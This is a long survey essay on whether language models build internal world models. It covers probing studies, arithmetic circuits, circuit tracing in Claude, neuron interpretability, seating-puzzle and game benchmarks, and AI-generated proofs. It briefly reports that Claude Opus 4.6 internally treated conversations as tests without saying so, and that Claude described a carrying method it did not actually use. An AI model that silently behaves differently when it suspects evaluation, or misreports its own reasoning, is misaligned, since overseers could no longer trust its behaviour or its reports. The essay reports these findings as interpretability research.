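Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, came closer to the Othello experiments. They trained a transformer on artificial programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training data included a few examples of the grid before and after each program ran, but never the grid in between. While the trained network wrote new programs, they probed its activity for the robot's state after each instruction, such as which way it was facing.

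The probes became more accurate during training, roughly in step with the network's ability to write correct programs. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument about Java code, because the network had examples of inputs and outputs. But those examples covered only the start and end of each run, and the network's activity reflected the steps in between.

A probe could in principle run the program itself if the network's activity contained a record of the instructions. As a control, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant, so that, for instance, "turn right" turned the robot left, and worked out where the robot would have been under the new meanings. They then trained new probes to read these altered states from the same activity. A probe that did all the interpreting should have learned either set of meanings equally well. The probes were less accurate for the altered meanings,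 so the network must have done some of the interpreting.

The control changes only the labels, not the network's activity, so it can't show that the network uses the states when it writes the next instruction. The network was also small and trained on a single artificial language, so it resembles Othello-GPT more than a general-purpose chatbot.

### Truth and the user

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked inside Llama-2 for a representation of whether a statement is true. They wrote simple statements, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means in English, and found a direction in the model's activity that separated the true statements from the false ones. Shifting the activity along this direction made the model more likely to treat false statements as true, or true ones as false.

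Garg checked how often the wording of a statement is enough to tell whether it is true. On most of the lists, a classifier that sees only short strings of letters and words does little better than chance. But on statements about which of two numbers is larger, the same classifier is 97% to 99% accurate, since a statement that begins "ninety-one is larger than", for example, is more often true than false. High probe scores within those lists are therefore weak evidence.

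Transfer between lists is much better evidence, because clues in the wording of one list are useless in another. Garg trained the text classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on the Spanish translations, where it was right 49% of the time. Marks and Tegmark's probes had been right 97% of the time on the same test. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated translations, the text classifier was right half the time and the probes were right 96% to 99% of the time.

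A direction for truth is hard to explain by surface statistics, even though it does not represent any particular situation. A true and a false translation can look equally plausible as strings of words, so the model has to compare the statement with something it has learned. The probes detect only the common result, so the model may make this comparison differently for each topic.

Garg's last case concerns what models represent about their users. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activity of Llama-2's chat version. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, compared with 92% to 98% for a classifier that saw only the text of the conversations.

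The problem comes from the conversations, which a language model wrote by playing users with particular attributes. The text makes those attributes so obvious that a probe has almost no room to show that the model inferred anything. Garg concludes that these accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. Settling the question would require conversations in which a person's age or education is harder to guess from individual words.

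### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

The best-known evidence for the heuristics reading in language models comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models had learned arithmetic only from ordinary training text.

The researchers first located the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic by running it on one problem, replacing a single part's output with its output from a different problem, and measuring how the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position in the prompt. From layer 16 on, the neurons at that position produce the answer. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, was enough to preserve most of the model's performance, though the set differs somewhat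 between addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

Each of these neurons responds to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within some range. The score of a possible answer *r* is then roughly

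score(*r*) = *a*₁*v*₁(*r*) + *a*₂*v*₂(*r*) + …

where *a*ᵢ is how active neuron *i* is and *v*ᵢ(*r*) is how much its fixed output pattern favours *r*. No single neuron has to identify the answer. In the table below, the first rule comes from the neuron in layer 24 and the other two are invented for illustration. Each rule adds one point.

| Possible answer to 226 − 68 | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 130 and 160 | Total |
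|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues defined a set of such patterns by hand and wrote a program to match neurons to them. The program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. The match can be loose, though, because a 60% overlap between the sums that activate a neuron and the sums that fit a pattern is enough.

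The researchers then ran two ablation experiments. In the first, they switched off every neuron that followed one kind of rule. Accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. In the second, they took a particular sum, listed the rules that should apply to it, and switched off neurons that followed those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. The second experiment is more convincing because the researchers could predict from the numbers alone which neurons a sum depended on.

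In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more rule-following neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong, so its mistakes don't come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support than they did on the sums it got right. Some fail to fire when their pattern is present, and others support the right number only weakly.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined the language model Pythia at several points in its training to see whether the rules had replaced an earlier method, and found no sign of one. From the first point at which Pythia was good at arithmetic, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons in each layer reduced its accuracy almost to zero.

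The researchers conclude that these models do arithmetic using neither a robust algorithm nor simple memorisation. They relate their work to the bag of heuristics in Othello-GPT, but find arithmetic more striking because no local rule could cover all possible results.

But "heuristic" means something different in Othello-GPT than in Llama's arithmetic. The Othello neuron L1N421 marks certain discs as the opponent's and is wrong about a sixth of the time. A Llama heuristic such as "the result lies between 150 and 180" is correct but incomplete for 226 − 68, and a neuron needs a fairly good estimate of the result to detect it. Many correct partial facts could add up to a sound procedure. Llama's procedure is unsound because individual neurons apply their rules unreliably.

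Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose a more unified account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, represent numbers along a helix, where distance along the axis reflects a number's size and the angle reflects remainders, such as its last digit. They argue that the models add by combining the positions of two numbers to find the position of the sum. If so, a neuron that responds to a range of results or to even numbers might be responding to part of the helix, and the bag of rules would describe one geometric method at the level of single neurons. Nikankin and colleagues had considered earlier evidence for wave-like number features and thought it only a partial explanation.

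Both studies used models that treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol. Nikankin and colleagues note that the written method taught at school requires separate digits, so models that receive numbers digit by digit might work differently.

### Two computations traced in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced whole computations in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of millions of features. Few of these features are active at once, and many are easy to interpret. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They drew these contributions as a diagram, then tested it by suppressing or boosting the same features in the real model.

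"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum as "near 92". The other uses only the last digits. It contains a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The last layers combine the two results into 95.

This works without carrying. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, only one number that close to the estimate has the right last digit. Here the range is 87 to 97, and the only number in it that ends in 5 is 95. The first path is a rough rule that would often be wrong by itself, and the second is a memorised table, but together they give the exact sum. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, so a model's account of its own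 reasoning is poor evidence about the mechanism.

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also used outside explicit arithmetic. It was active in a list of citations where the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

The second example is a two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answers "Austin". The researchers found that the features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Claude could instead have learned a surface statistic, that "Dallas", "state" and "capital" tend to occur near "Austin". Texas doesn't appear in the question, just as D5 doesn't appear in the opening D6, C6, C5.

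They then replaced the Texas features with those active for California in a similar question about Oakland, and Claude's answer changed to Sacramento. When they used features for the Byzantine Empire instead, the answer changed to Constantinople. As with the edited discs in Othello-GPT, the answer changed to the one that is right for the edited fact. A fixed association between Dallas and Austin could not explain this.

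The diagram also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. So Claude uses both an intermediate fact and a shortcut to answer the same question, and both support the same answer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suspected that something similar happens in Othello-GPT late in a game. Whether Claude as a whole relies on world models or heuristics is therefore too coarse a question, because the answer can differ between tasks and even between two paths that contribute to the same word.

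The example is evidence that Claude uses a fact it was not given as a step in its reasoning. It is weaker evidence for a world model in the full sense, because Dallas's location in Texas is fixed and Claude doesn't have to update it as the text goes on.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are its successes. Each diagram covers a single prompt. The substitute features leave part of the model's activity unexplained, and the diagrams take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attends to one word and ignores another.

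In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits using the model's own neurons and found that this required no more components than using the usual learned features. If that holds widely, researchers may not need a substitute network, which leaves part of the model's computation unexplained.

### How far single neurons can be read

The case for a bag of heuristics rests largely on neurons that follow readable rules. For years, most researchers thought such neurons were rare in language models, because a typical neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues against this view. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves and estimated that roughly 90%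 of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on how much weak activity one ignores and on what counts as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activity at each step, its average prediction penalty rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

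A neuron can be interpretable without representing anything in the world. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that makes the word "John" more likely, whether the name refers to the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The two share only the name, so this neuron represents the word rather than either John. Other parts of the model have to determine which John the text is about.

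Shone and Dunlap studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Recall thus seems to use several interpretable paths that support the same answer, much as several rules support the same answer to a sum. This redundancy would explain why switching off a few neurons often has so little effect in both Othello-GPT and language models.

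Being able to read each neuron doesn't make the whole model easy to explain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Tigges and colleagues' test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model needs per word to keep its prediction penalty from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rises about twentyfold, so a full explanation of a single prediction gets longer as models grow.

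The connections between components are a further obstacle. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) consider what it would take to read a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. Because all of a model's features share the limited space of the residual stream, two features that never occur together in real text can still be strongly connected. Such a connection looks like a rule but does nothing useful. They call these connections interference weights and studied them in a one-layer transformer. In a full-size model, researchers would have to separate interference weights from the real mechanism before they could decide whether that mechanism is compact.

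### Giving up on the complete explanation

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems with more direct uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in December. The Anthropic team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact, but a complete account of this kind has proved difficult to produce.

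Besides difficulty, Lindsey cites urgent safety work, including investigations of why models have misbehaved, and the fact that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Neither team concluded that models lack orderly mechanisms. But until researchers can account for everything a model does on a task, a traced circuit can show that one mechanism is present without ruling out others. Proponents of heuristics can still suspect that the untraced part is a mass of special cases, while proponents of world models can suspect that it contains more structure.

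Nobody has a list of the states that text describes, but one of the newer methods doesn't require researchers to decide beforehand which facts to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a vector from the model's residual stream into a written description, and the second reconstructs the vector from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more of the vector's content the description must have conveyed.

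The researchers used this on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some of the descriptions indicated that the model was treating the conversation as a test, although it had written nothing saying so. Whether a conversation is a test is part of the situation behind the text, and a researcher with a fixed list of labels could easily leave it out. The descriptions also mentioned traits of the user that one could infer from the conversation, such as gender or occupation.

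The old problem with powerful probes is severe here, because the copy that writes the descriptions starts out as a complete language model. Even if the vector contained little more than a summary of the words so far, that copy could infer the user's occupation itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked their main findings with other methods. The most useful check on a finding about how the model represents its situation would be an intervention like those on Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

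## Do large language models act as if they had a consistent picture of a situation?

Behavioural tests need no access to a model's internal activity, so researchers can run them on commercial models whose weights are secret. It is hard, though, to find a situation that ordinary sentences can describe and whose possible states can all be listed. Vafa and colleagues used seating puzzles for this in their 2024 study, which also covered Othello and taxi routes.

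### Seating puzzles

In these puzzles, three people sit in three seats, and each statement, such as "A is in seat 1", rules out some of the six possible arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements that remain. A new statement is valid if it fits at least one of them.

Suppose A, B and C sit in a row of three seats. If a model reads only "A is in seat 2", the possible orders are BAC and CAB. If it instead reads only "B is two seats away from C", B and C must sit at the ends, which leaves the same two orders. The further statement "B is in seat 3" fits CAB, so it is valid in both cases. A model that accepts it in one case and rejects it in the other has treated the same state as two different states. This example is invented, but Vafa and colleagues give one in which GPT-4 contradicts itself in the same way.

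They tested eight language models, which could write out their reasoning before answering. For compression, they took 100 states, reached each through two different lists of statements, and checked whether the model gave the same verdicts on five further statements after both lists. A single mismatch counted as a failure for that state. For distinction, they measured only recall. They took statements that were valid after one list but not after another, and calculated the share that the model judged correctly in both cases. They also checked whether the models could solve puzzles whose statements allow only one arrangement.

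| | Fully specified puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Flipping a coin | | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Accepting every statement | | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last two rows follow from the definitions of the scores and show why neither score means much alone. For example, GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on compression, but its recall was worse than a coin flip's, perhaps because it gave the same verdict too often.

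The paper is inconsistent about the highest compression score. Every model scores below 40% according to the main text and at most 0.35 according to the appendix, but the table lists Qwen 1.5 (110B) at 0.53. Without that model, the highest score would be Mixtral's 0.35, so the researchers probably wrote the text before adding Qwen's result.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that language models can solve such puzzles without a coherent world model. GPT-4's scores are certainly poor, but ordinary mistakes could also produce them. Suppose each of the five comparisons has the same independent chance *d* of a mismatch. A compression score of 0.21 then requires

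(1 − *d*)^5 = 0.21, so *d* ≈ 0.27

A mismatch occurs when exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. If each verdict is wrong with probability *e*,

2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.27, so *e* ≈ 0.16

A model that tracked the arrangements but misjudged one statement in six would therefore score about as badly as GPT-4. The distinction score implies a somewhat higher error rate of one in four, since (1 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.56. Deciding whether a statement is still possible is also harder than reading off who sits where when only one arrangement is left, so GPT-4's perfect score on the fully specified puzzles doesn't mean the other questions should have been easy for it.

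Checking whether the errors depend on the wording could separate the two explanations. If GPT-4 consistently misjudged "B is two seats away from C" but not "A is in seat 2", it would be responding to the sentences more than to the arrangements. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its scores can't be carried over to the models of late 2026.

### Predicting unlabelled forces

In an appendix to their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tried a version of their orbit experiment on three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't train these models further, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with an "outcome" for ten of them, and the models had to give the outcomes for the rest. The outcomes were the strength of the gravitational force, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

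A model that recognised the force could have worked out the rest from a single value. The two masses don't change during an orbit, so Newton's law reduces to

*F* = *k* / *r*²

where *r* is the distance from the sun and *k* is a constant. In the example prompt that the researchers published, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) at step 2 and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Here *r*² is 728.3, so *k* is about 0.0212. At the last step the planet is at (−20.28, −15.66), *r*² is 656.5, and the force should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The other nine known values would confirm the guess.

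Most of the predictions were poor. The researchers again searched for the formula that best fitted each model's predictions. The formulas were simpler than those for the network trained on orbits, though they note that the smaller number of solar systems may explain this. Newton's law appears many times in these models' training text, so they had presumably learned it but failed to apply it to unlabelled numbers.

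But the test also requires a lot of arithmetic. In the published example, the planet's distance from the sun changes by only about 5% from the first position to the last. A smooth curve through the ten known values would probably come close to the right answers without any theory of gravity. If a model failed even on a case like this, the cause could as easily be careless calculation over hundreds of numbers as the lack of a picture of the solar system. Asking the models for the formula, or letting them write a program to calculate the answers, would distinguish between these explanations. The experiment is also small, with five solar systems and three models.

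### Agents with a simulator, and a new number game

Two studies from 2026 use "world model" to mean a program outside the language model that simulates the environment, so they add less to the case against language models than they first seem to.

In January 2026, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested nine models that handle both images and text in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. The models came from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, and the most capable was GPT-5. Some tasks required the models to act, for example by crossing a frozen lake without falling in or pushing boxes onto marked squares in the puzzle game Sokoban. Before each action, a model could try it out in an exact copy of the environment. The copy's predictions were always right, yet most models did slightly worse on average when they had access to it, though the GPT-5 models did not. Some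 models used the copy in fewer than 1% of cases.

This tests how well agents use a tool. It doesn't compare two routes to the same state, and low use of the simulator is ambiguous, because an agent with an accurate picture of its own would have little need for one. The fall in performance is more relevant, because each agent received real and simulated outcomes in a single running record and had to remember which moves it had actually made and which it had only tried out. Qian and colleagues trace most of the failures to agents asking the simulator poor questions, misreading its predictions and struggling to turn them into actions. Confusing the real with the hypothetical would be a failure of state tracking, but we can't tell from the averages how common it was.

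For *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues invented a game called FLUX in May so that it could not have been in any model's training data. The game starts with the row 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. Two players, the Shrinker and the Amplifier, take turns doubling a number or halving it, rounding down, and a number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one number is left, and the Amplifier wins if the total exceeds 20. If neither has happened by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers are left, and the Amplifier wins otherwise.

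GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each played 200 games against a program trained by playing 30,000 simulated games. The program won 79% of the games and the language models won 11%; invalid moves accounted for the rest. Alaswad and colleagues link the losses to unstable state tracking. For instance, the models sometimes chose a position that no longer existed in the row.

The result is weak evidence for that claim because the prompt showed the current row at every turn, so the models didn't have to track anything. Choosing a number that wasn't in the row was therefore a reading mistake. The match was also lopsided, because the program had long practice and the language models had none. Even so, the language models playing Shrinker beat the program's Amplifier in 6% to 14% of games, which the program's own Shrinker never did. As Amplifier, they won 10% to 16% of games, little better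 than random moves, which won about 10%. All three models were well out of date by May 2026, and the researchers present the experiment as an illustration, not a general comparison.

They also make a theoretical argument that applies to newer models. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*^*n*. For *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 1,000, that is about 0.00004. They conclude that a system that only predicts the next word should become incoherent over long chains of reasoning. But the calculation assumes that the model never finds and corrects its own mistakes.

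### Proofs that nobody had written

Long mathematical proofs are a hard test of that argument, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation. The proof includes a version written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

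*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) reports that AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

A model can't recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but a solution to a less famous problem may lie unnoticed in an obscure paper. The organisers of the First Proof challenge tried to avoid this by choosing ten research questions that were unlikely to be in any training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI models solved more than half of them in February, with varying amounts of human help.

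Surface statistics in the narrow sense can't explain these results either. A system that knew only what proofs tend to look like might have, say, 100 equally plausible continuations at each of 50 important steps. That gives 100^50 = 10^100 possible proofs, and a checker such as Lean would have to reject nearly all of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results took between 1 million and 20 million tokens (words or parts of words), far too few to search through that many proofs. The system must have been choosing its steps largely by what follows from what. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, which brute search can sometimes find, so the system didn't depend on finding those.

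The proofs draw on existing work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his own, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a different field, in the solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as possible. Someone had to see that the technique applied to each problem, and the wording of the problems would hardly have suggested it. Sauer also repeats the common remark that human mathematicians each rely on a few tricks. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a less familiar code, a way of writing information so redundantly that a few spot checks will expose errors. Proofs in this area often use codes, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code".

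A network with thousands of separate techniques, each reliable in its own area, could produce the same proofs if it could also choose well which to try and discard failures. It would be a very powerful bag of heuristics, so the proofs don't show that the system has a single coherent model of mathematics. A proof also requires only one line of reasoning that works, whereas a model fails the compression test on a state if it contradicts itself once. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, so about nine attempts in ten did not lead to a published result. Within days OpenAI had also withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

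Moshkovitz found the Unique Games proof almost impossible to read without help from an AI. The proof cites earlier work without explaining why that work applies despite known impossibility results, and the properties of one central construction are scattered across the paper. OpenAI's model Astra could gather them when she asked. The proof might be disorganized because the process behind it was, or it might just be badly written.

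The failed attempts would be more informative about consistency. With thousands of problems, researchers could look for cases where the system accepted a statement in one attempt and its opposite in another. They could also pose the same problem in two equivalent forms, as with the seating puzzles, and compare the answers.

### Keeping track in writing

The *p*^*n* argument and the seating puzzles both assume that the model's answers come from the network alone. But current language models usually write out their reasoning, and that text can record the state of the situation.

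Othello-GPT can't update a full board move by move because it runs out of layers. A language model can avoid this limit by writing down the position after each move, because it receives everything it has written so far as input and runs all its layers again for every new word. After D6, for example, it would write that Black has discs on D4, D5, D6 and E5 and that White has one on E4. It could then work out the effect of C6 from that text without looking at the earlier moves. A 60-move game takes 60 of these updates, but the network needs only enough layers to do one at a time.

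Such notes are not a world model as defined for Othello-GPT, because they are outside the network's activity, but the network and its notes together can store, update and use the state. In principle, a researcher could easily test whether the model relies on the notes by changing the written colour of D5 from black to white and letting the model continue. The model is using its notes if its next moves fit the altered board, and must be getting the position from somewhere else if they still fit the real one.

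Written reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency, as the seating puzzles show. GPT-4 could have listed the remaining arrangements, of which there were at most six, and either set of statements would have given the same list. It must often have skipped this step or made a mistake. A model's account of its reasoning can also differ from what the network computes, as when Claude described carrying the 1 in a sum it had solved differently. Notes that later steps depend on are better evidence of the model's reasoning than an explanation given afterwards. But models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and on those problems the network's activity has to represent the state.

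A program can keep track of the state more reliably than prose can. In the FLUX study, a language model turned the written rules into a working simulator, but language models played the game badly without one. A model that can run code could use a program to update the row of numbers, then check it before each move. But access to a simulator may not help. Most of the agents that Qian and colleagues tested had a perfect simulator and gained nothing from it.

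A long formal proof can be consistent without the network representing all of it at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The text records what has been established, and Lean rejects any line that doesn't follow, so much of the finished proof's consistency can come from the text and the checker. Outsiders can't easily judge how much comes from the network. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released prompts and condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its 372 results.

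## Does a board representation show that language models understand the world?

People soon cited Othello-GPT as evidence about much larger systems. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Andrew Ng (2023), who co-founded the deep-learning team Google Brain, called it a compelling demonstration that large language models build world models. He had previously avoided asking whether AI systems understand anything, because no agreed test separates real understanding from the appearance of it. He still considered the question philosophical, but now felt comfortable saying that language models understand the world to some extent.

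The inference goes from one small transformer to large ones, from a game with a few exact rules to the world that text describes, and from representing a state to understanding it. Ng supported the extension to ordinary text with an observation unrelated to Othello, that models trained to follow instructions in English can also follow instructions in other languages. This suggests that a model can represent an instruction's meaning independently of its language, but it doesn't show that the model tracks a changing situation.

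Ng discusses the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to write Chinese answers to Chinese questions, and Searle argued that a computer likewise follows rules without understanding. Ng cites the common reply that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper might understand Chinese even if no part of it does. That reply removes an objection to machine understanding, but it gives no reason to think that a particular machine understands, so Ng's case still depends on the claim about world models.

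Kenneth Li, lead author on the original Othello-GPT paper, had been more cautious in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an essay published in The Gradient earlier that year. Li compares the network to a crow outside a window, listening to two friends call out their Othello moves. The crow can't see the board, but it starts calling out legal moves too. One friend then finds birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the position on the board. When the other friend rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position.

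Li concludes that the crow relies on more than surface statistics, but declines to say whether it understands what it hears. The crow may not know what makes a move good or why anyone would want to win. Li also notes that the Othello researchers knew the board and the rules in advance, but for a real language model they know at best a small fraction of the world model.

### From one small network to large ones

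Nanda thought his linear probes slightly strengthened the evidence that a next-word predictor can learn a model of the world. But he was already convinced that transformers do more than match patterns, partly from using language models and partly because of induction heads. These attention heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. After "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". Millière and Buckner point out that this also works for strings that never appeared in training, so the head is applying a procedure rather than recalling which words usually go together.

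Nanda therefore sees Othello-GPT as convincing evidence that world models are possible, but as little evidence of how often they occur in language models. A network has limited space, and he expects it to use that space for a world model only if doing so improves its predictions enough. Othello-GPT uses the board for every prediction, whereas a language model would rarely need a world model.

Suppose, for illustration, that knowing the board doubles the probability a network gives to the correct next move, which lowers the penalty for that prediction by log 2, or about 0.69. Othello-GPT predicts only Othello moves, so the reduction applies to every prediction. If only one word in a million of a language model's training text is an Othello move, the average reduction is 0.0000007 per word. A large enough model might still learn the board, since it has far more capacity, but the incentive is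 much weaker. Tracking more common situations, such as who is speaking or where a character is, would reduce the average penalty more.

Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* suggests that people form abstract models because their memory, speed and energy are limited, while a network with many parameters can store a huge number of specific rules. But Nanda thinks Othello-GPT probably has more parameters than its task requires, whereas language models always have too few for theirs. By Mitchell's reasoning, language models should therefore be under more pressure than Othello-GPT to replace specific rules with general ones.

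Nanda also expects that any world model in a language model would be one mechanism among many. People could then easily find prompts whose wording triggers a different mechanism and leads the model to contradict its world model. If he is right, inconsistent answers to questions such as the seating puzzles show that a model doesn't always rely on a world model, but not that it lacks one.

Some researchers still generalize very quickly from Othello-GPT to large language models. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes Othello-GPT as the cleanest demonstration of a world model and says that "the same structure appears at scale", citing the maps of places and dates that Gurnee and Tegmark reported in Llama-2. Unlike Othello-GPT's board representation, which changes with every move, those maps stay the same as a text goes on. The evidence that Llama-2 has a map at all is also weak.

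### From a game to the world that text describes

Millière and Buckner regard the Othello studies as tentative evidence that transformers can acquire world models "at least in toy domains". They expect a network to use shortcuts until these stop improving its predictions. On this view, a language model would develop a world model only if its training text contained enough information to work out the relevant part of the world and training put enough pressure on the model to do so.

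Othello meets both conditions unusually well. The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, so millions of games show how captures work, and a network that did not account for captures would make many illegal predictions. Text is less complete because writers leave out what their readers already know, although it also states many facts outright. A model can also often predict the next word well without tracking exactly what is happening.

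In 2024, Millière and Buckner found little evidence that most language models met these conditions, and noted the lack of intervention experiments on the most capable models. Researchers have since done some, including one that replaced the representation of Texas with that of California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. That result supports extending the conclusions from games to text for a single fact, but it is weaker evidence about situations that change as a text goes on.

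The answer also depends on what kind of model is meant. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a scale proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, which ranks models by the questions they can answer. The lowest level is a lookup table of memorised answers. A map of the solar system can show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, which has moving parts, can also show where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier.

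Mitchell compares the geographical representations in language models to maps, and compares the models' ability to follow who is doing what in a story to orreries. In early 2025, she knew of little evidence that language models contain anything like a detailed simulator.

Othello-GPT doesn't fit neatly on this scale. With a researcher's help, it can predict legal moves in some situations that never happened. If the researcher changes D5 to white in the network's board representation, it predicts the moves that would then be legal. But this edit changes only the position, not the rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network could work out what would be legal if a move flipped only the outermost discs.

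### A definition without understanding

Three of the original Othello-GPT researchers later wrote a definition that avoids the word "understanding" altogether. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, begin with a world that produces data. In Othello, let *w* be the game being played and α the process of writing down its moves. The network's layers up to some point, *f*, turn the list of moves into an activity vector, and a probe, *g*, turns that vector into a board. The network contains a world model if

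*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

where φ(*w*) is the board that a person would record by looking at the game. In other words, reading the board from the network should give the same result as looking at the real one. Both *g* and φ must be simple, or the definition would be too easy to satisfy. In practice the two sides need only match approximately.

They add further conditions to rule out uninteresting cases:

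| Condition | Requirement | Evidence from Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | An equally simple function can't get the board from the input | Knowing who placed each disc gives a linear predictor 81% accuracy, compared with 99% for one that also uses the network's activity |
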